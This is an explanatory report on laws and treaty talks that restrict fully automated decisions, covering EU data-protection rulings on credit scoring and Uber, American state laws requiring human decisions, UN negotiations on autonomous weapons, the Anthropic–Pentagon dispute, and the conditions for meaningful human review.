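The 2023 case known as SCHUFA is named after a German credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay a debt and supplies the scores to banks and other firms. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers. OQ then asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. When the data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, OQ took the authority to court.

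Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the CJEU had not had the opportunity to interpret Article 22 before this case. The court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to offer, keep or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in people's protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, applicants would have to ask the bank for an explanation it did not have, and the credit agency that had the explanation would not be required to give it.

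The ruling undermines the common defence that a human made the final decision. If a bank employee signs every refusal but follows the score, the automated decision has already happened at SCHUFA. A ban on autonomous payments could apply the same test to a clerk who approves 2,000 invoices a day, because she too draws strongly on the software's recommendations.

The word "strongly" is hard to apply because the CJEU set no threshold for it. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores. Its staff may have followed the score blindly, or they may have examined all 100 files and agreed with an accurate score 97 times. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so a court would need to know what the staff looked at and how long they spent on it to tell the two apart.

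Austria's Supreme Administrative Court faced this problem two weeks later, in a case about a program that sorts jobseekers by their chances of finding work. Advisers at the state employment service formally made each decision about support, and a lower court had found that sufficient. The higher court overturned the judgment because the advisers' formal responsibility did not settle how far the program's result determined their decisions.

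Credit scoring continued after the SCHUFA judgment. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law validly authorised the scores; if it did, they would fall under one of the exceptions to the ban. The German government drafted a new legal basis for scoring in 2024, but the bill lapsed when parliament's term ended early.

### Uber's reviewers

SCHUFA and the banks were separate companies, but in the cases against Uber, the same company ran the software and employed the people who were supposed to check it.

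Uber closed the accounts of some drivers its software had flagged for possible fraud, which ended their work on the app. Several drivers sued in Amsterdam with the support of a British drivers' union and Worker Info Exchange, a group that campaigns for workers' access to their data. Uber replied that specialists on its risk team had examined the cases and decided to close the accounts. The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023. Uber had failed to show what its reviewers contributed or what qualified them to judge, and none of them had spoken with the drivers. The court concluded that the human role was little more than symbolic, so Uber had to explain to the drivers how it had reached the decisions.

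Both courts considered the same reviewers, but they reached different results, mainly because the Court of Appeal demanded more evidence from Uber. It is sensible to put the burden of proof on Uber, since a driver can't know what happened in an office in another country, while Uber can produce its records and call its staff as witnesses. A ban would be far harder to enforce if the authority had to prove instead that there was no real oversight.

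In companion rulings on Uber and its competitor Ola, the Court of Appeal also found automated decisions in more routine operations, such as allocating rides. No single ride matters much to a driver, but the software's decisions together determine what the driver earns. AI agents pose a similar problem if they make thousands of decisions, none of them significant alone.

The drivers won, but Uber did not immediately give them their explanation. In October 2023, the District Court found that Uber had not fully complied and owed €584,000 in penalties for the delay.

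### What counts as an explanation?

In the next important case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a phone contract worth about €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated the customer a poor credit risk. When the customer asked for an explanation, the agency again cited trade secrecy.

The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that people subject to solely automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The company could instead explain how different data would have changed the result, for example by telling an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the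 disputed material to the regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

This kind of explanation is fairly easy to give for a conventional credit formula. An engineer can change one input, run the formula again and compare the scores. An agent built on a large language model may answer differently when it receives the same application twice, so the engineer would need to run each version many times to tell whether the change made a difference. The model's written reasoning can't replace these tests, because it can leave out what influenced the answer. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling may therefore restrict language models in lending and recruitment more than the word "solely" does, because a company that cannot explain its automated decisions cannot lawfully keep making them.

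### Few cases and small fines

A company that violates Article 22 risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators have seldom imposed fines near these limits. Sebastião Barros Vale and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna surveyed the GDPR's first four years in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (2022), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. They found 19 court rulings and more than 50 enforcement decisions, opinions and pieces of general guidance from regulators.

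The better-known actions by regulators in which automated decisions played a part include these:

| Year | Regulator | Company | Main complaint about automated decisions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Finland | Svea Ekonomi, a lender | Rejecting loan applicants above an age limit | Order to change its practice |
| 2021 | Italy | Foodinho, part of the delivery company Glovo | No adequate safeguards for riders whom software rated and assigned work | €2.6 million |
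| 2021 | Italy | Deliveroo | Similar failings | €2.5 million |
| 2023 | Berlin | A bank | Not explaining why software had refused a credit card | €300,000 |
| 2024 | Italy | Foodinho | Similar failings, several years after the first investigation | €5 million |
| 2025 | Hamburg | A financial company | Not explaining why software had refused credit cards | €492,000 |

The fines in the table add up to less than €11 million, and the Italian ones also punished other violations. By comparison, the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 in a single case about transferring personal data to the United States. Regulators mostly objected to missing safeguards and explanations, and did not treat automation itself as the offence. Foodinho was fined twice, which suggests that the first fine did little to deter it.

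Most of the court cases began with one person who was refused a loan or a phone contract, or who lost a job. They usually don't know whether software made the decision, and may get only an explanation from a lawsuit. The drivers who won against Uber had support from organisations. Regulators can also investigate on their own initiative, as the Italian authority did with the delivery companies.

Several features of the rule help explain why there have been few cases. Companies can often rely on its exceptions for consent and contracts. They can also add a human reviewer to avoid the ban, and a regulator who suspects that the reviewer is nominal has to study logs and interview staff. An authority with few staff has good reason to start with violations that are much easier to prove. For example, an inspector can tell that a privacy notice lacks required information by reading it.

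There may also be few cases because companies obey the ban. A bank that employs real reviewers because of Article 22 never appears in the enforcement record, so the number of such banks is unknown from that record. Experiments are needed to find out whether their reviewers correct the software's mistakes.

### Britain rewrites the rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a section headed *Automated individual decision-making*, which has applied since February 2026. Under the new section, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, a company must consider the extent to which it used profiling to reach the decision.

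This definition is broader than a literal reading of "solely", because it includes decisions without meaningful human involvement, such as those where a clerk only presses a key. But under the Act, a British company no longer needs consent, a contract or a special law to automate an important decision, unless the decision draws on sensitive data. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A lender can therefore automate its refusals by default and involve a person only when an applicant complains, much as it could when Britain treated the European rule as a right to object.

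The weaker duty probably made it easier for Parliament to adopt the wider definition, since companies may go on making the decisions it covers. In a criminal ban, the same wording would put every company with a hurried reviewer at risk of prosecution. Ministers could also narrow the rule without a new Act of Parliament, because they can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

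### The EU considers a smaller change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data and technology. The new text would have listed the conditions under which a company may automate a decision, instead of stating a right with exceptions. The conditions would have been the three existing exceptions, but automation could have counted as "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made the decision.

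A regulator can now ask a lender why its staff could not assess applications themselves. People assessed loans for centuries before computers, so a strict reading of "necessary" leaves little room for the contract exception. The Commission's wording would have made that argument much harder to use against lenders.

Several member states objected to the Commission's change, and the governments' first compromise text dropped it. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* calls Article 22 a key safeguard against harmful automated decisions and describes the Commission's proposal as an attempt to weaken it.

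By April 2026, the governments were discussing a version that kept the article but still helped companies. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note explaining that version, describes it as preserving the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions. A recital would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if automation is not the only way to make it. Recitals guide courts but cannot override a law's articles, so this is weaker than what the Commission wanted. A lender could still cite the recital if a regulator asked why it did not use people to make its decisions.

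The governments settled their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The summary in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* covers cookies, scientific research and the reporting of cyber incidents but does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the April recital survived. Negotiations with the European Parliament could begin only once the Parliament had its own position. The existing Article 22 still applies until the two agree and the changes take effect.

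### American laws that require a human decision

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. Some states require a person to make particular decisions, and their laws are often more specific than Article 22 about who must decide.

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, followed reports that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected claims in bulk. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that a treatment is not medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or modify care for that reason. The Act does not stop insurers from using software to approve claims, so they need a professional only for decisions that could harm the patient. The state's Department of Managed Health Care enforces the Act for most health plans, and its Department of Insurance does so for other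 insurers. Both rely largely on their existing powers, including fines, and a wilful violation by a health plan can be a crime.

Illinois went further for psychotherapy in August 2025. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act bars anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work, such as scheduling, and to draft treatment plans that she reviews and approves. She may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or communicate therapeutically with clients. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

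Under the Illinois Act, human approval makes an AI-written treatment plan legal, but it would not legalise a therapy chatbot, even if a therapist read every conversation afterwards. Because the legislature banned chatbot therapy itself, inspectors do not have to judge whether a therapist's supervision was real. They only need to establish that the software was providing therapy, which can also be difficult because a company may market the same chatbot as a wellness companion. Neither the Illinois Act nor the California insurance law appears to have produced a widely reported penalty so far.

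California added two more laws of this kind in 2026. AB 1979 bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September. The Act leaves employers more freedom than a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone, which is how CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* summarises it.

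According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that "primarily relies" on such a system must have a human corroborate the decision, using either the data behind the software's output or other evidence, such as personnel files and witness interviews. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

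The second level addresses the weakness in the word "solely", because a manager must check the software's output against something, not just sign it. But the Act lets her check it against the same data that the software used, so she may repeat the software's error. Suppose a program recommends dismissing a warehouse worker because his scanner recorded few parcels. The manager opens the scanner records, sees few parcels and confirms the recommendation. If she had spoken to his supervisor, she would have learned that the scanner had been broken for a week.

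The Act's broad definition of an automated decision system covers any computational process based on machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement, if it materially affects people. The Act excludes spam filters, calculators and databases, among other things. Listing exclusions is a simple way to deal with the over-inclusive definitions that cause trouble in a general ban. It works here because the rule applies to only two kinds of decision.

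The Act's narrow scope was a political compromise. In 2025, Newsom vetoed a broader bill of the same name. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would have covered nearly all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion, and protected independent contractors as well as employees. The Act he signed therefore does not protect gig drivers whom the law treats as contractors, although losing access to an app can harm them as much as a dismissal.

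SB 947 takes effect on 1 July 2027, so it has no enforcement record. It adds a part to the state's Labor Code and, according to National Law Review, exposes employers to significant litigation. A worker's best chance of bringing a claim will come from the written notice an employer must send after relying primarily on the software. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a human corroborated the output and name someone to contact. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

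However, the Act does not define "primarily relies", and the employer initially judges whether its own decision meets that test. An employer that decides the software was only one of several factors sends no notice, and the worker it dismissed may never find out that software was involved.

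## Why have states not agreed to ban autonomous weapons?

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons its parties consider indiscriminate or excessively injurious. In September 2026 they agreed on a description of an autonomous weapon, but in November they could not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The CCW works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, and some of the countries that build autonomous weapons do not want binding rules. The lack of a definition, a problem for every proposal for a general ban on autonomy, is therefore not the main reason these talks have failed.

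### Identify, select and engage

A group of governmental experts wrote a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems over three years. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft after each round of talks. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), in its version of 18 December, describes such a system in a single sentence, and delegations disputed nearly every phrase of it.

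- **"A functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components.** The system need not be one object. A camera on a mast, a computer in a truck and a gun on a hill are one system if they work together.
- **"Can identify, select, and engage a target".** An earlier draft said only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the choice of functions as one of the most debated issues of a 2025 session. Because the three verbs are joined by "and", adding one makes the description narrower. A simple landmine goes off under anything heavy enough, so it arguably identifies nothing.
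- **"Without intervention by a human operator" in carrying out these tasks.** A person may have launched the weapon and told it where to go. The text adds that a weapon still counts if an operator set the parameters of its targets, so it covers a drone that an officer has told to look for one model of radar.

Despite the word "lethal", a weapon also counts if its owner uses it only to damage objects or injure people. The text "characterises" these weapons rather than defining them, so states can change the wording or exclude some types later.

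The experts had still not agreed on these phrases when they met for their last session on 31 August 2026. According to a machine-made transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), delegations had asked the chair to move or delete "functionally integrated", add a reference to lethality, and say something about time. South Africa wanted the phrase "positively identify", so that the description would require some certainty about the target. That would have been a mistake in a legal definition because it could have excluded a drone that often confuses tractors with tanks.

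Hours before the group adopted its report on 4 September, the chair read out his understanding of the final wording. The description now depends on what a system "is capable of". The group had considered and rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or main function. The description therefore covers a weapon that can attack by itself, even if its crew approves every shot.

He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets". If officers spot a column of six tanks and fire a missile at it, they have determined the targets themselves. If they send a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a district, the drone selects which tanks to attack, and the exception does not apply. The Pentagon draws a similar line between autonomous and "semi-autonomous" weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) says that semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets or target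 groups that a human operator has selected, and gives "fire and forget" missiles as an example.

The description thus leaves out guided missiles of that kind, as well as drones whose pilots choose the targets by remote control. It also leaves out software that only recommends targets to an officer. This is a large omission, because if officers approve the recommendations without checking them, the strikes are little different from autonomous ones. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* reports that the United States used AI to identify and prioritise targets for air strikes in its war on Iran, and that Pentagon investigators listed excessive reliance on that software as one of the factors in a flawed attack.

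The description is also very broad. Warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim. A United States working paper explains that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon was meant to describe Phalanx and the Aegis air-defence system, which navies have used "for decades without controversy". A treaty that banned everything capable of selecting and engaging targets would ban both systems.

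### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

For this reason, even most campaigners don't ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach. In the final session, Brazil defended it on behalf of about forty states and Algeria on behalf of the African parties.

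The December text follows the same plan. Its first tier prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It also prohibits aiming any autonomous weapon at civilians, or using one if its effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" as that law requires.

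Nearly all of this is already illegal with any weapon. The rule about anticipating effects comes closest to being new, but it also refers back to existing law. The first tier therefore prohibits unlawful weapons and attacks, including those that involve autonomy, rather than autonomy itself.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended two firmer rules in its working paper for the final session (ICRC, 2026). The first would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly, and the second would limit the rest to targeting "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A lorry becomes a military objective only when soldiers use it, and a machine can easily misclassify it. These rules would be easier to apply than the December text, since an engineer knows whether she is training a system to recognise people or tanks. They would still permit a Phalanx.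 Sri Lanka and the Holy See also asked for a ban on targeting people.

The second tier in the December text covers how states should control the remaining weapons. They should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks a weapon can make alone. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, and operators should be able to deactivate it in time. These measures are sensible, but the text words them with "should", which makes them recommendations rather than obligations.

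The text lost substance in the last week. On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph under which states would not manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In another session, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, and that "should" might weaken duties states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text.

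Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames states including Russia and the United States for other cuts to the text. The adopted version no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, or a weapon's predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch still considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiations because it affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

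Some states that joined the consensus thought they were accepting little. Türkiye, for example, joined on conditions. Its delegate said that every "must" in the text reflected only obligations a state already had, that references to human judgement created no new legal standard, and that the report should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

### How much human control?

Participants in these debates have used three competing phrases to describe the human's role. Suppose an officer sends a drone to patrol twenty square kilometres for two hours and destroy any air-defence radar it finds, and nobody approves the individual strikes.

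Campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", but no treaty defines the phrase. If an officer launched a drone that attacks radars, they would want to know whether she understood what it might attack, could foresee the consequences and could still stop it. She might meet those conditions in an empty desert but not near an airport, where civilian radars operate. A government could not tell from the phrase beforehand whether her mission was legal.

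The December text asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The officer has a better chance of meeting this standard because she has limited the area, the time and the type of target, as the text recommends. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegations whether using the term meant accepting that people can exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects its target. By the final session, the wording in the draft had become "control and human judgment". Britain preferred this wording because only humans exercise judgement, while states place control measures on their systems. The African group wanted judgement to come before control and inform it. Türkiye insisted that neither term required constant direct control of a weapon.

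The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires designers to let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, as quoted in Surf Wiki, an online encyclopedia. An officer's judgment in launching a drone could be enough to meet this requirement. Senior officials must certify some autonomous weapons before the department may develop or field them, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

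All three standards leave room for argument about the officer's drone, but the more important difference is who settles it. Under the directive, the Pentagon decides whether its own weapons allow enough judgement. Russia takes a similar position, accepting that human control is important but wanting each state to choose its form. A binding treaty would let other governments accuse a state of violating it.

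### The November conference

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reports that Russia, the United States, India and Israel were chiefly responsible for preventing negotiations in 2021, when the parties agreed only to ten more days of talks. Supporters were in a stronger position when the seventh conference opened on 16 November 2026. They had a text that everybody had adopted, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 states ready to negotiate, 70 of them voting members of the CCW.

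Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Their proposal had plenty of company.

| Who | Proposed next step | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots | Negotiate a protocol within one year | Yes |
| The seven states | Open formal negotiations | Yes |
| The conference president | Negotiate a protocol within two years | Yes |
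| Britain, France and Germany | Negotiate an instrument | Left open |
| United States | Five more years of talks | No |
| Outcome | "Develop" an instrument within two years | Left open |

The campaigners made their case in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The proposals by the president and the larger powers come from a Reuters story that Cyprus Mail published as *US and Russia resist binding rules on AI weapons* (2026). Reports conflict on whether the three European powers support a binding law. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, lists them as opponents, but IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* lists France and Germany as supporters. Reuters' version is probably the most accurate, because a country that wants to negotiate first and settle the legal form later can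 be taken for either a supporter or an opponent.

The United States set out its reasons for not agreeing to a ban in a working paper of 4 November, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg, which cites Newsweek. The United States argues that humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It says states could adopt voluntary rules sooner than a treaty and update them as technology changes, and would avoid having one set of law for countries that ratify a treaty and another for those that don't. It also argues that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians.

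The last claim is plausible for some weapons, since a missile that can recognise a bus in its path and turn away is better than one that can't. But Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR that such systems struggle with context and that the risk of misidentifying a target is "incredibly high". Armies rarely publish how often their weapons hit the wrong thing, so outsiders cannot check either statement. The ICRC also argues that present law does not deal sufficiently with the specific risks of these weapons, whose users may not know exactly what they will strike, or when and where. This legal argument does not depend on error rates.

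Russia went further than the United States in opposing new rules. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said there was no convincing argument for any new restriction or prohibition and claimed that autonomous weapons had big humanitarian advantages. In November, Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state backed the demand. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks deliberately, while American delegates sought a text everyone could accept. Before the September session, however, the United States had formally approached at least six governments to seek support for its position, according to Military Times' *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*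 (2026).

The UN talks ended on 21 November. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties wrote "develop" instead of "negotiate" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The expert group now has two years to work out an instrument and recommend its legal nature. The instrument could still be a binding protocol, but any protocol would again need consensus.

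Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty was still open. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. According to A News, it reminded governments that 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument in a resolution that a UN General Assembly committee approved in October.

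The 163 votes for the resolution don't mean that 163 states want a ban, because it called for "an instrument", which need not be binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* cites Reuters as saying that about 100 countries support binding rules within a fairly short time. The General Assembly also votes by majority, so a country can lose there without giving anything up and still block an agreement in the CCW.

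### Two drones that look the same

Governments that would accept a ban in principle have a further reason to hesitate. They might obey it while an enemy cheats.

Two drones with identical cameras, chips and warheads can differ only in their software. One finds a vehicle, sends its picture to an operator and waits for her to approve the strike, while the other strikes without waiting for approval. An inspector could not tell them apart by examining the hardware. He could find the difference in the code if the owner let him read it, but the owner could install the other version within an hour of the inspection.

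The capability test avoids part of this difficulty. If both drones can attack without human control after a change of settings, an inspector may reasonably treat both as autonomous weapons without establishing which setting was on. But the category then includes many drones that people do supervise, and a treaty would still have to regulate how armies use them, which an inspector can't see in a warehouse.

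The war in Ukraine shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell, even after an attack, whether a weapon acted autonomously. Common Dreams cites a New York Times report that Russia has deployed drones able to identify and strike targets without a human making the final decision, and says that one of them killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July. IBTimes UK, citing the German news agency DPA, reports that experts see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Both may be accurate, since a drone that can strike without a human decision does not always do so. The wreckage looks the same whether or not a human made the decision.

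The December text does not provide for international inspectors. States would review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. Inspections would be hard to negotiate because Türkiye put on record that nothing in the final report should require it to share source code or training data.

One reply from supporters of a treaty is that each weapon could keep a log of what its sensors detected, who approved the strike and when. The weapon's owner would keep the log secret but immediately send an international body a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters the file. If another state later complained about an attack, the owner would hand over the log and the body would check it against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had edited it. This system would not reveal an attack that nobody logged, and it could show that an operator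 pressed "approve" but not that she looked at the picture. The deletion of "traceability" from the September text makes such a system less likely.

A treaty could also set design limits that an inspector can measure, such as a drone's range, flight time and explosive payload. These limits restrict the damage an autonomous drone can do, whatever its software. A rule that the weapon must be unable to fire without a radio link would come closer to requiring human supervision. Armies have a strong reason to refuse such a rule, because an enemy could disable the weapon by jamming the link. The Congressional Research Service cites the need to operate where communications are degraded or denied as a main reason for wanting autonomous weapons.

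States most readily accept the **national weapons review**, in which a government's lawyers examine a new weapon before the army uses it. Many states already have this duty under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The December text extends the review to modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, which would include a software update that removed the need for an operator's approval. The review would help a conscientious government find such changes early, but it wouldn't stop a government that wanted to cheat, which would approve its own weapon and keep the review secret. The text only encourages states to exchange their review practices.

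Nobody has a method that would reliably catch a state determined to cheat. That may not rule out a treaty, because states have banned weapons before without being able to verify every promise.

### Landmines and blinding lasers

States banned blinding lasers under the CCW in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The protocol, which has no inspectors, prohibits lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers that measure distances or guide bombs, even if these sometimes injure eyes. Purpose works as a test here because a weapon built to blind people has few other uses. The experts rightly rejected a purpose test for autonomous weapons, since an army can use the same drone with or without an operator's approval. Armies could also give up blinding lasers easily because they had other ways to stop soldiers, whereas many now see autonomy as a way to win.

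Landmines are a closer parallel, because armies had relied on them for generations. When the CCW's parties failed to agree on a complete ban in the 1990s, Canada and other governments negotiated one outside the CCW, without its consensus rule. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, and its members report and destroy their stocks. A ban on autonomous weapons could not rely on the same steps where autonomy is a software setting, because a setting is not a physical object that people can count, blow up or find in a field years later.

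The United States, Russia and China never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty still seems to have influenced some outsiders. The United States, for example, hardly used anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, although it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure, and a country that left it might need only a software update to rearm.

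Since at least 2021, campaigners have suggested negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This would give willing states a binding treaty with real prohibitions, possibly including the ban on autonomous weapons that target people proposed by the International Committee of the Red Cross. It would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel, whose weapons most worry the treaty's supporters, unless they joined. Continuing in the CCW for two more years keeps those countries in the negotiations but lets each of them block an agreement.

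### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government and Anthropic disputed the same question in early 2026. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon under terms that excluded their use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it heard the case.

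Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on autonomous weapons than their dispute suggests. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that present AI models were too unreliable to control them. He did not call for a permanent ban. The Pentagon said it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but it objected to letting a supplier write the rule. However, the Pentagon's own rule is a directive that it can rewrite without asking Congress, so a change in policy could end that assurance.

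The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence authorisation bill would make commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over lethal force, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* reported on 17 June 2026. The draft would prohibit using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also restrict the use of such technology to launch nuclear weapons and to monitor or target people in the United States.

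The phrase about human judgement comes almost word for word from Directive 3000.09. Putting it into a statute would stop a future defence secretary from deleting it. The statute would not outlaw the officer's radar-hunting drone, or any other weapon that the Pentagon believes allows enough human judgement, so calling the clause a "ban" overstates its effect.

The nuclear clause would forbid using AI to launch nuclear weapons at all if the words about human judgement apply only to other lethal force. If those words also cover nuclear launches, AI could play some part in a launch as long as people exercised an "appropriate" level of judgement. A flat prohibition is easier to defend for nuclear weapons than for drones, because launches are so rare and so grave that requiring a human decision has little downside. Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep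 control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though neither country can inspect the other's launch software.

In June the clauses were still a committee draft. To become law, they would have to stay in the bill through votes in both chambers and negotiations to merge the Senate and House versions, and the president would then have to sign it.

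## Does a human in the loop make a system less than fully autonomous?

A company can comply with many possible bans on full autonomy by paying someone to approve what its software does. Whether that person makes the system less autonomous depends on what would happen without them. Suppose a clerk approves the payments made by a software agent that handles invoices. If the agent would make exactly the same payments while the clerk was on holiday, the clerk's approval doesn't make it less autonomous.

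A clerk who supervises a flawless agent may be doing her job well even though she changes nothing. It is better to ask whether she would stop a bad payment if the agent proposed one.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the agent proposes to pay €8,000 to a regular supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. To stop a possible fraud, the clerk needs the authority to refuse the payment without asking the manager who bought the software. She needs information, such as the old and new bank details side by side. She needs enough time to phone the supplier, and enough competence to recognise a sudden change of account as a common sign of fraud. She also needs an incentive to disagree. If her manager counts the payments she clears and makes her justify every refusal, approving is the safest choice for her.

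Even a reviewer who has all of this may trust the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of this bias in aviation and AI-assisted medical diagnosis, and adds that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the clerk pays a fraudster because the agent raised no alarm. In a commission error, she follows the agent's wrong advice, for instance by refusing an honest supplier although the correct paperwork is in front of her.

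### Forty-one policies

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by computer, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input, which none of them defined precisely. Green drew three requirements from these seven: the reviewer must be able to overrule the software, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on the software.

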